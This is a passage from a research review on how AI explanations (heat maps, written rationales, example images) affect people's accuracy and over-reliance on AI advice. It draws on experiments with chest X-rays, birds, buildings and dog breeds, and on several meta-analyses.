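An explanation can contain true statements and still support a false conclusion. For example, the X-ray may show a cloudy patch in the lower left lung, but the AI may misinterpret it. A reader who checks the statement against the image finds the patch and feels reassured.

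Revealing and convincing explanations help people because the quality of the explanation matches that of the suggestion. With these explanations, people who saw both a heat map and a written explanation were 6.3 points more accurate than people who saw only the suggestion, and 7.1 points more accurate than people who saw a written explanation but no heat map. (The gain from combined explanations is given as 4.3 points elsewhere in the paper.) When explanations were misleading or confusing, heat maps lowered accuracy by 4.9 points and combined explanations lowered it by 3.9 points, although the evidence for the second figure is weaker.

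The correctness of written explanations made less difference. When the AI was right but its explanation was poor, people with written explanations were 6.6 points more accurate than people with heat maps, because they were more willing to accept the suggestion anyway. That willingness hurt their accuracy when the AI was wrong. Heat maps seem to have been more useful as a warning. When participants correctly rejected a suggestion, they rated less correct heat maps as more useful.

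Kayser and colleagues registered their study in advance but made many comparisons. After they corrected for this, some effects were no longer significant. The benefit of combined explanations was still significant when the quality of the explanation matched that of the suggestion.

The model produced an explanation for each X-ray and the radiologists rated it afterwards, so the researchers did not assign correct and incorrect explanations at random. A wrong suggestion may come with a plausible explanation because the X-ray resembles a case of the suggested disease. People might then accept the suggestion because of the image, even without the explanation. The statistical analysis allows for some X-rays being harder than others, but it cannot fully remove this problem. The problem affects the comparison between styles less, because the same classifier made the suggestions in every condition.

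### Expert birdwatchers and mismatched examples

Morrison, Spitzer and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Imperfect XAI on Human-AI Decision-Making*, studied incorrect explanations with 136 people who each identified 12 birds. Participants named each bird, saw the AI's answer with an explanation, and then answered again. The AI was right on six birds and wrong on six, and three explanations in each group were correct.

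Some participants read a computer-generated description, such as "this is a bird with a yellow belly black stripes on its breast". The researchers counted a description as incorrect if it conflicted with a field guide's account of the species the AI had named. Other participants saw the three training photographs that the network represented as most similar. The researchers counted these examples as correct if all three showed the named species and incorrect if at least two did not.

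When the AI's answer is wrong, an explanation that is correct in this sense can therefore support the mistake, and an incorrect one can reveal it. In one case, the AI mistook a Tennessee warbler for an orange-crowned warbler, but all three of its examples were Tennessee warblers. The explanation therefore counted as incorrect, even though it pointed to the right species.

An initial test separated 83 experts from 53 non-experts. The table shows the share of birds participants identified correctly. The figures before advice were calculated by subtracting the reported gains, interpreted as percentage points, from the figures after advice.

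| Participants | Explanation | Before advice | After advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | Description | 48.2% | 56.9% |
| Experts | Examples | 45.8% | 55.4% |
| Non-experts | Description | 6.3% | 45.8% |
| Non-experts | Examples | 8.3% | 43.0% |

The experts were more accurate than the AI, which was right 50% of the time, and more accurate than they had been alone. The non-experts could name hardly any of the birds and mostly followed the AI, which greatly raised their accuracy. We can learn little from their RSR because they were so rarely right at first.

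For experts, the correctness of the examples made a large difference. When the AI was wrong, experts kept 57% of the right answers they had started with (their RSR) if the examples were incorrect, but only 29% if they were correct, meaning that all three photographs showed the species the AI had wrongly named. (According to one sentence in the paper, people kept more right answers with correct explanations, but the averages and the regression coefficient both contradict this.) With descriptions, RSR was 9 points higher when they were correct, a difference that could easily be chance.

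Correct examples also helped when the AI was right. Non-experts' RAIR was 26 points higher with correct examples than with incorrect ones, and experts' was 16 points higher, though the evidence for experts is weak. Three matching photographs thus made people more willing to accept the AI's answer, whether it was right or wrong. Casolin and colleagues found a similar pattern when they compared groups with and without example photographs.

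Morrison and colleagues combine the two differences into a measure they call deception of reliance. With C for correct explanations and I for incorrect ones, it is:

Deception of reliance = √((RAIR_C − RAIR_I)² + (RSR_C − RSR_I)²)

For experts, the score was 0.32 with examples and 0.11 with descriptions. It measures how strongly people respond to the correctness of an explanation, not how much harm this does, although its name suggests that incorrect explanations deceive people. The formula counts changes in either direction, so an expert who keeps a right answer because the photographs do not match the AI's label adds to the score, even though the mismatch helped.

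The experiment also varied how assertive the explanations sounded. Some used words such as "definitely" and "clearly", some used "might be" or "appears to be", and some used neither. The wording had no measurable effect on RAIR or RSR with either style. Kayser and colleagues suggested that written explanations may increase reliance because they sound assertive or human. The bird experiment doesn't support the idea about assertiveness, although adding a word or two is a mild test of it.

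Morrison and colleagues warn against using their results to decide which style is better, because the descriptions and the examples gave people different information. Many descriptions were general enough to fit several species. The correct and incorrect explanations also came with different bird photographs, so here too differences in difficulty may explain part of the effect. Everyone saw an explanation, so the experiment cannot show whether any of them was better or worse than none.

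### What people learn from a wrong explanation

A cleaner way to test whether correctness matters is to give people the same correct advice and randomly vary whether the reasons for it are true. Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues (2025) did this in *Don't Be Fooled*, where 160 participants classified photographs of buildings as Art Nouveau, Art Deco or Georgian. Everyone classified 6 buildings alone, then 12 with or without help, then another 6 alone.

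The researchers divided participants into four groups of 40. GPT-4o supplied the advice and the explanations, and the advice was always right. Incorrect explanations described features of a different architectural style, but the researchers avoided errors that people could spot just by looking at the building. The 2024 preprint of the same paper gives these results:

| Help with the 12 buildings | Accuracy with help | Later accuracy alone | Score for describing the styles |
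|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.8% | 51.3% | 57.2% |
| Advice only | 87.9% | 65.4% | 62.4% |
| Advice and correct explanation | 92.5% | 72.5% | 60.0% |
| Advice and incorrect explanation | 86.0% | 63.3% | 54.6% |

Incorrect explanations lowered accuracy by 6.5 points compared with correct ones. Compared with advice alone, the difference was only 1.9 points and was not significant. Because the AI was always right, people in the three groups with advice could only make a mistake by rejecting it, which is under-reliance. The experiment therefore couldn't measure over-reliance, although the preprint mistakenly treats the higher number of rejections with incorrect explanations as a sign of it.

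Schemmer and colleagues suggest that explanations teach people about the task. In the later test, which people took without any help, those who had seen correct explanations scored 7 points higher than those who had seen only advice. This fits the suggestion, but a rough calculation that treats all the answers as independent gives a margin of error of about 8 points.

Spitzer and colleagues' results support a weaker claim than the "misinformation effect" they describe, in which wrong explanations damage what people know. People who had seen incorrect explanations later scored 9 points lower than those who had seen correct ones, a difference that was significant only at the researchers' lenient 10% threshold. They scored about the same as people who had seen advice alone and 12 points higher than people who had received no help. But their written descriptions of the architectural styles were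 worse than those of the advice-only group. Some of them seem to have learned to recognize the buildings without learning the right reasons.

Such gaps in knowledge could affect reliance later. Someone who has learned false signs of Art Deco is less able to check the next suggestion, and may accept a mistake because it agrees with what the AI taught them. This is plausible, but the experiment ended before anyone could observe it.

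### Opposite results with pictures

*Follow Me, Everything Is Alright (or Not)* (Walter, 2024) reports an online image-classification experiment that randomly assigned 126 people to different conditions. When explanations appeared beside confidence scores, people gave up fewer of their right answers (higher RSR) but also corrected fewer of their mistakes (lower RAIR).

Casolin and colleagues found the reverse with example photographs, which raised RAIR and lowered RSR. Both experiments used images and these two measures. People may have become less willing to change their answers in Walter's experiment and more willing in Casolin's bird experiment, without getting better or worse at telling right advice from wrong. Walter's result is for explanations combined with confidence scores, so it may not hold for explanations alone.

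In *Do Language Models Help or Harm?* (Naiseh, Zieni and colleagues, 2026), participants identified dog breeds with help from an AI. Its predictions came with either a Grad-CAM heat map alone or a heat map and a narrative explanation by GPT-4o. Each participant saw both formats, with both right and wrong predictions. The narratives made people more confident, especially when the AI was right, but did not improve accuracy overall. When the AI was wrong, people accepted its prediction more often if they had read a narrative.

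On chest X-rays, adding a written explanation to a heat map did not make people less accurate when the AI was wrong. People who saw both were about 1 point more accurate in those cases than people who saw only the heat map, which is practically no difference. Both experiments added sentences to Grad-CAM heat maps, so the broad categories of "visual" and "written" do not explain why the results differ.

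The X-ray and dog-breed experiments differed in both their participants and their explanations. The X-ray explanations imitated radiologists' notes and named things a trained reader could look for. A fluent description of a dog's ears and muzzle may fit several similar breeds equally well, and a reader who doesn't know the breeds has little to compare it with. Naiseh and colleagues did not set out to test this interpretation, but it fits the idea that explanations help when people can check them.

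### How the mix of explanations can reverse a result

An experiment's average result depends on how often the AI's mistakes come with convincing explanations. Let s be that share. Let g be the change in acceptance of wrong advice that a convincing explanation causes, and b the change that a poor explanation causes. Then:

Change in over-reliance = s × g + (1 − s) × b

Suppose convincing explanations raise acceptance of wrong advice by 10 percentage points and poor ones lower it by 6. If 80% of the AI's mistakes come with convincing explanations and the rest come with poor ones, over-reliance rises by 6.8 points. If only 20% come with convincing explanations, it falls by 2.8 points. The effect can therefore differ between two experiments even if the people, images and style of explanation are the same.

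Researchers often determine, sometimes without meaning to, how many of the AI's wrong answers come with explanations that reveal the error. In the maze experiments, every explanation of a wrong answer contained a visible error, and explanations reduced over-reliance when the mazes were hard. Bansal and colleagues' law-school experiment gave a competent argument for every wrong answer, and its results pointed towards more over-reliance with explanations. This difference in the explanations could by itself have pushed the results in opposite directions, though differences in effort and subject matter may also have contributed.

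Kayser and colleagues chose their X-rays so that explanations of every level of correctness appeared about equally often. They note that wrong suggestions normally come with much less accurate explanations than correct ones do. If explanations that reveal whether a suggestion is right are more common in ordinary use than in their sample, heat maps would help more in a clinic than the experiment's averages suggest.

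The same reasoning applies when the advice is right, so it could explain why the effect of highlighting on RAIR differs by about 17 points between hotel reviews and birds. RAIR should rise if the highlighting draws attention to something useful, and it may fall if the highlighting marks an irrelevant part of the image.

The buildings experiment suggests that correctness could produce a gap of that size. People without help were wrong on 39% of the buildings. If people with advice would have been wrong equally often at first, and nobody gave up a right answer that the AI confirmed, then people with correct explanations switched to the right answer in about 81% of the cases where they needed to, and people with incorrect explanations in about 64%. These estimates of RAIR are approximate because participants never gave a first answer. But the items were all pictures, the explanations were all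 in sentences, and the researchers assigned correct and incorrect explanations at random.

Nobody knows whether this happened in the hotel and bird experiments, because neither team had experts rate the highlighting. For hotel reviews, it is hard to say what would make a rating correct. A radiologist can judge whether a heat map marks the diseased part of a lung, but no one can point to the words that make a review fake. A researcher could test whether the marked words are more common in fake reviews, but that would show only that the words are useful clues on average.

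### Whether a style can suit one medium better

These results weaken the case for a simple contrast between images and text, but they do not refute it. Casolin and colleagues suggested that the effect of an explanation's style may differ between media. That may be true even if there are large differences between styles, and even if the medium has no effect of its own.

There are good reasons to expect such differences. People can compare a photo of a bird with three others almost at once, but to compare a hotel review with three others, they have to read all four. A written explanation can describe what is distinctive about a highlighted wing, so it may add more to an image than to a text, which is already in words. On X-rays, a heat map can show which part of the image a written explanation refers to, which may be why the two worked well together.

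People may also differ in which explanation styles they can use. In *Imperfections of XAI*, Spitzer, Morrison and colleagues (2025) consider whether people think more readily in words or in images, using a bird study that again had 136 participants. They report that the effect of this cognitive style on decisions depended on whether the explanation was a description or a set of photographs. An explanation style that suits the image being classified may therefore still not help someone who thinks more readily in words.

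To find out whether a style suits one medium better, researchers would have to compare the same two styles on both. With highlighting and sentences, for example, the quantity of interest is:

Interaction = (highlighting − sentences, on pictures) − (highlighting − sentences, on texts)

Each term is the effect of that explanation style on over-reliance, compared with advice alone. A result of zero would mean that the choice of style matters equally for images and text. Experiments that use only images can estimate the first bracket but not the second.

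Cau and colleagues' experiments on digits and Yelp reviews come closest to a direct comparison of images and text, and highlighting had nearly the same effect on agreement in the two. But no one rated the explanations for correctness. If the heat maps for digits were better or worse than the highlighted words for reviews, the effects of medium and explanation quality would be mixed even in this comparison.

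There is direct evidence that, for images, changing the explanation changes how people rely on the same AI. No experiment has shown as clearly that highlighting affects over-reliance differently for texts than for images. For now, differences between explanations are therefore a better-supported reason for the conflicting results than the difference between images and texts. However, the evidence on whether an explanation's correctness matters when the AI is wrong comes from items that also differed in other ways.

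## Other differences between the studies, and what pooled analyses find

Two studies could use the same pictures and explanations and still reach different conclusions, because they may differ in how often the AI is right, who takes part, what participants earn for a correct answer and how many items each person judges.

### How often the AI is right

Suppose that in a binary task an explanation raises acceptance of the AI's right suggestions by h points and acceptance of its wrong ones by f points. If a is the share of items on which the AI is right, then:

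Change in accuracy = a × h − (1 − a) × f

Suppose people follow the AI 10 percentage points more often, both when it is right and when it is wrong. Over-reliance rises by 10 points, but the effect on accuracy depends on how often the AI is right. Accuracy rises by 9 − 1 = 8 points if the AI is right 90% of the time, and falls by 6 − 4 = 2 points if it is right 40% of the time.

With more than two possible answers, accepting a wrong suggestion lowers accuracy less, because some people would otherwise have given a different wrong answer. If the people who accept wrong suggestions would otherwise have been right only half the time, those suggestions lower accuracy by 3 points instead of 6 in the 40% case, and accuracy rises by 1 point overall.

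In the used-car experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, explanations raised appropriate reliance by about 3 points on average. The AI was right on three-quarters of the cars. If explanations raised acceptance of right and wrong advice equally, acceptance rose by about 6 points. The same rise would have produced no gain in appropriate reliance if the AI had been right on half the cars.

*Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Alufaisan and Marusich, 2020) reports that the AI's accuracy was the strongest predictor of people's accuracy. Participants could tell to some extent when the AI was right, but explanations did not significantly affect how well they could do so.

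### Choosing items that the AI gets wrong

Many experimenters pick items so that the AI is right on only about 60% of them, and some go down to 50%. They do this because over-reliance can only occur when the AI is wrong. Suppose two groups of 100 people judge 20 items each. If the AI is right on 60% of the items, each group sees 800 wrong suggestions, and the difference in over-reliance has a margin of error of about 5 points. If it is right on 95%, each group sees only 100, and the margin grows to about 14 points. (Both figures treat all answers as independent and assume that people accept about half of the wrong suggestions.)

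Current models make far fewer errors on tasks such as naming a bird. The hotel task may be an exception, since the text of a review may not contain enough to show whether its writer stayed there. An invented comparison shows what rarer errors could do to over-reliance:

| | AI right on 60% | AI right on 97% |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong suggestions per 100 items | 40 | 3 |
| Share of them that people accept | 50% | 90% |
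| Wrong suggestions accepted per 100 items | 20 | 2.7 |
| Suggestions to check for each error found | 2.5 | 33 |

Over-reliance is much higher with the stronger AI, but people give far fewer wrong answers. They also have less reason to check. If a right answer earns 50 cents, checking every suggestion perfectly earns 20 cents more per item than accepting everything from the weaker AI, but only 1.5 cents more with the stronger AI. On the cost-benefit account, an explanation would have to make checking almost effortless before people bothered to do it with the stronger AI.

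A better model's errors may also be harder to spot. A weak classifier can fail on items that people find easy, as Bansal and colleagues' classifier seems to have done on book reviews. A better model avoids most of those errors, so a larger share of its errors will be on items that people also find hard, and its explanations for them may contain no obvious flaw. Experiments with weak classifiers cannot test this, so their rates of over-reliance do not reliably predict over-reliance on current models.

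### What people know and what they stand to gain

People's own ability matters as well as the AI's. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, describe an experiment by Cabrera and colleagues with two tasks, one on fake hotel reviews and one on birds. Both tasks used the same interface, the same pool of participants and an AI with 73% accuracy. Participants saw the AI's prediction and sometimes a description of its accuracy on that type of item.

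| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

If people's mistakes were independent of the AI's, a person who always knew whether to trust the AI or themselves would have scored about 88% on the hotel reviews and 95% on the birds. Participants came close to that limit on birds but not on reviews. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to trust the AI. So the contrast between reviews and birds can arise even when the AI doesn't explain its reasoning.

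Difficulty also varies within an experiment, so the average effect depends on the mix of easy and hard items. Suppose an explanation lowers over-reliance by 15 points on hard items, where it saves a lot of work, and raises it by 5 points on easy ones. If a quarter of the items are hard, the average effect is zero. If three-quarters are hard, over-reliance falls by 10 points. Vasconcelos and colleagues avoided this problem by reporting results for easy, medium and hard mazes separately.

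The way a study pays participants can encourage or discourage acceptance of the AI's answers. In their review task, Bansal and colleagues set the bonus so that nobody could earn it just by following the AI. The hotel experiment paid for every right answer, so participants who knew they were guessing could sensibly follow the AI if they thought it was more accurate than their guesses.

Most of the evidence comes from novices. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used people with no special knowledge of the task. A novice who cannot judge the item has to judge the explanation by how convincing it seems, but an expert may notice that a highlighted feature is irrelevant. Seven of the 22 experiments used a simulated AI, which lets researchers decide exactly what its errors look like.

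### Whether long runs of trials encourage over-reliance

Many experiments that found over-reliance gave each person 20 to 50 items. Zhang, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Is Overreliance on AI Provoked by Study Design?*, suspected that people tire during such long runs and stop thinking about the AI's suggestions.

In one study, 47 people read 50 short biographies and chose each person's occupation from five options. A simple classifier's prediction appeared above each biography, and some participants also saw LIME highlighting. Some did all 50 biographies in one session, while others did ten sessions of five, at least an hour apart. Each block of five contained exactly one wrong prediction, so the researchers could track over-reliance over time. Participants received a 10-euro voucher, and the most accurate could win another 5 euros.

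People put in less effort over time. In the single-session groups, the fitted trend for time spent on each biography fell from about 24 seconds to about 10. Over-reliance rose by about 1.5 percentage points per block, or 13 points from the first block to the last. If that trend holds elsewhere, an experiment with 50 items would show about 4 points more over-reliance than one with 20, even with the same people and the same AI.

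On the fitted trend, over-reliance among people who had short sessions with explanations was about 11 points higher than in a single session, and it rose just as fast. It fell slightly among those who had short sessions without explanations. Zhang and colleagues warn against reading much into this contrast because each group had only about 12 people.

The trend analysis also overstates the certainty of these results. It treats the ten block averages in each group as separate observations, although the same few people produced all of them. When Zhang and colleagues compared participants' overall rates of over-reliance, neither the kind of session (p = 0.21) nor explanations (p = 0.48) made a significant difference.

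The experiment cannot show why over-reliance rose. Participants may have got tired, or they may have come to trust an AI that was right four times out of five. Many complained about the number of sessions, so the short sessions may have been as tiresome as the long one.

People can over-rely on an AI without a long series of tasks. Kim and colleagues asked only eight questions, and people agreed with 78% of Theta's wrong answers even without an explanation. In Cau and colleagues' experiments on digits and reviews, each person made only one decision, and explanations still changed how often people agreed with the AI.

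### What explanations add on average

Meta-analyses combine the results of many experiments, which should even out some of these differences. To put different tasks on one scale, researchers divide the difference between two groups by how much individuals vary:

Standardized mean difference = (average of one group − average of the other) / standard deviation

By convention, an effect size of 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues, 2022) pools results from nine articles on classification. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) does the same with 27. The 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues covers all kinds of AI help, with or without explanations. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) covers generative AI and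 uses AI agents to find the papers and extract the numbers.

| Meta-analysis | Evidence pooled | Comparison | Effect (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schemmer and colleagues, 2022 | 11 comparisons, 999 people | AI with explanation against AI alone as support | 0.07 (−0.15 to 0.30) |
| Schemmer and colleagues, 2022 | 33 comparisons, 5,083 people | AI with explanation against no help | 0.59 (0.39 to 0.79) |
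| Haag, 2026 | 68 comparisons, 7,706 people | AI with explanation against AI alone as support | 0.09 (0.01 to 0.16) |
| Haag, 2026 | 38 comparisons, 4,589 people | AI with explanation against no help | 0.52 (0.28 to 0.76) |
| Vaccaro and colleagues, 2024 | 370 effect sizes, 106 experiments | People with AI against people alone | 0.64 (0.53 to 0.74) |
| Vaccaro and colleagues, 2024 | 370 effect sizes, 106 experiments | People with AI against the better of the two alone | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) |
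| Vaccaro and colleagues, 2026 | 1,955 effect sizes, 420 papers | People with AI against people alone | 0.53 (0.45 to 0.61) |
| Vaccaro and colleagues, 2026 | 171 effect sizes, 54 experiments | People with AI against the better of the two alone | −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18) |

Only the comparisons with people who had AI help but no explanations isolate what an explanation adds, and they show a very small effect. In the experiments behind the 2022 figure, the standard deviation of people's accuracy was mostly between 5 and 12 percentage points, so an effect of 0.09 standard deviations is a difference in accuracy of about 0.5 to 1 percentage point.

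All four meta-analyses pool accuracy or other measures of performance, which can hide a change in over-reliance. If the AI is right 80% of the time, and an explanation raises acceptance of right suggestions by 2 percentage points and of wrong ones by 8, accuracy in a binary task does not change (0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 8 = 0). Over-reliance may therefore rise substantially, or fall, even when the average effect on performance is near zero.

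### Chance and selective reporting

If the true effect is as small as 0.09, experiments would produce conflicting results by chance alone. With 100 people per group, the margin of error is about ±0.28, so in roughly one experiment in four, people shown explanations would be less accurate than those who weren't. Researchers would need about 1,900 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect.

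Haag estimates that about half of the variation between the 68 comparisons is not due to chance. Without the five most unusual comparisons, that share drops to 15% and the average effect barely changes. Most of the results on accuracy are therefore consistent with a single small effect plus chance, though the same may not be true of over-reliance.

Even the small average may be too high. Haag rated each study's risk of bias based on factors such as how researchers assigned people to groups, whether they excluded many participants and whether they had chosen their analysis in advance. The average effect was 0.05 in studies with low risk, 0.11 in those with some concerns and 0.28 in those with high risk. Without the high-risk studies, the overall effect falls to 0.07, and its interval includes zero (−0.01 to 0.15).

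Exploratory analysis makes false findings more likely. A team that tests three styles of explanation on accuracy, agreement, RAIR and RSR makes 12 comparisons. If no explanation has any effect and the tests are independent, there is a 46% chance that at least one result will be significant at the usual 5% level.

Haag also compared kinds of explanation. The effect on accuracy was 0.11 for feature-based explanations, 0.07 for example-based ones and −0.02 for counterfactual ones, which show how the item would have to change for the AI to give a different answer. These effects did not differ significantly (p = 0.49). Each category combines good and bad explanations from many tasks, so the comparison cannot rule out effects like those Kayser and colleagues found when they compared heat maps and sentences on the same X-rays.

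### Text against other kinds of data

The 2022 meta-analysis by Schemmer and colleagues compared people who had the AI's answer and an explanation with people who had no help. The effect was 0.72 for text (interval 0.50 to 0.93) and 0.01 for tables of data (−0.24 to 0.26). AI support was therefore more useful on the text tasks, but the explanations may not explain the difference, because the AI's answer alone might have been just as useful.

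The tasks also differed in subject. Seven of the eight comparisons with tables involved predicting whether defendants would reoffend or break the terms of their release. The eighth involved predicting income, and its effect was 0.78, close to the average for text. Of the 23 text comparisons, 14 came from Bansal and colleagues. In all three text comparisons on toxic online comments, the estimated effect of AI support was to lower accuracy. The subject of the task may therefore matter more than whether the information is presented as text or a table.

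There were too few image studies to pool, but the paper lists individual comparisons with AI alone as support, and these show no advantage for text. The three text comparisons all come from the experiment on toxic comments, with effects of −0.09, −0.02 and 0.01. Among the image tasks, the effect was 0.50 for judging the fat content of meals from photographs and 0.02 for dog breeds, where the "explanation" was only a confidence score.

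In the same list, explanations had opposite effects on accuracy in two tasks that both used tables and had two possible answers. In experiments by Alufaisan and Marusich and their co-authors, people who saw rules explaining the AI's prediction were 3.9 points less accurate at predicting reoffending than people who saw only the prediction, and 3 points more accurate at predicting income. By the meta-analysis's figures, the gap between these effects is larger than its margin of error. Neither the form of the data nor the number of possible answers can explain the difference.

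### When people and AI do better together

In their 2024 meta-analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues compared people working with an AI to whichever of the two was better alone. The average effect size was −0.21 without explanations and −0.25 with them, where negative values mean the combination did worse, and the difference was not significant. The combination outperformed both when people alone were better than the AI (0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (−0.54). They suggest that researchers should pay less attention to explanations and more to who is better at the task and how to divide the work.

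Their results also vary with the number of possible answers. The effect was −0.53 for binary tasks and 0.11 for tasks with more categories (interval −0.17 to 0.39). However, the AI was much stronger than people on the binary tasks, where people with AI beat people alone by 0.56 but did worse than the AI alone by 0.17. On the tasks with more categories, people with AI beat people alone by 0.70 and the AI alone by 0.87, so people and AI were roughly level. The difference in effect may therefore come from how strong the AI was relative to people, rather than from the number of answers. The effect was 0.07 for images and −0.17 for text, with intervals that overlap widely.

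None of these figures shows whether explanations work differently on different tasks. That would require estimating the effect of explanations for each kind of task and comparing the estimates. Vaccaro and colleagues expect such interactions to exist but say they had too few studies to detect them. Haag did not compare kinds of task and could not test the role of the AI's accuracy.

The newest evidence is more favourable to explanations. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro and colleagues find that people gained more from generative AI when it gave an explanation (p = 0.002). This result comes from comparing different experiments, which may also differ in other ways. For example, people also gained more when the AI was stronger than they were, and explanations may be more common in those experiments. Vaccaro and colleagues call the analysis exploratory and did not correct for multiple comparisons.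 The gain is relative to people working alone, so it does not show whether people accepted fewer of the AI's errors.

Raees and Papangelis come closer to pooling results on reliance itself. In the experiments they reviewed, the changes tested by researchers improved appropriate reliance in seven, worsened it in five and had no explicit effect in six. But not all of these changes were explanations, and the count gives a small experiment the same weight as a large one.
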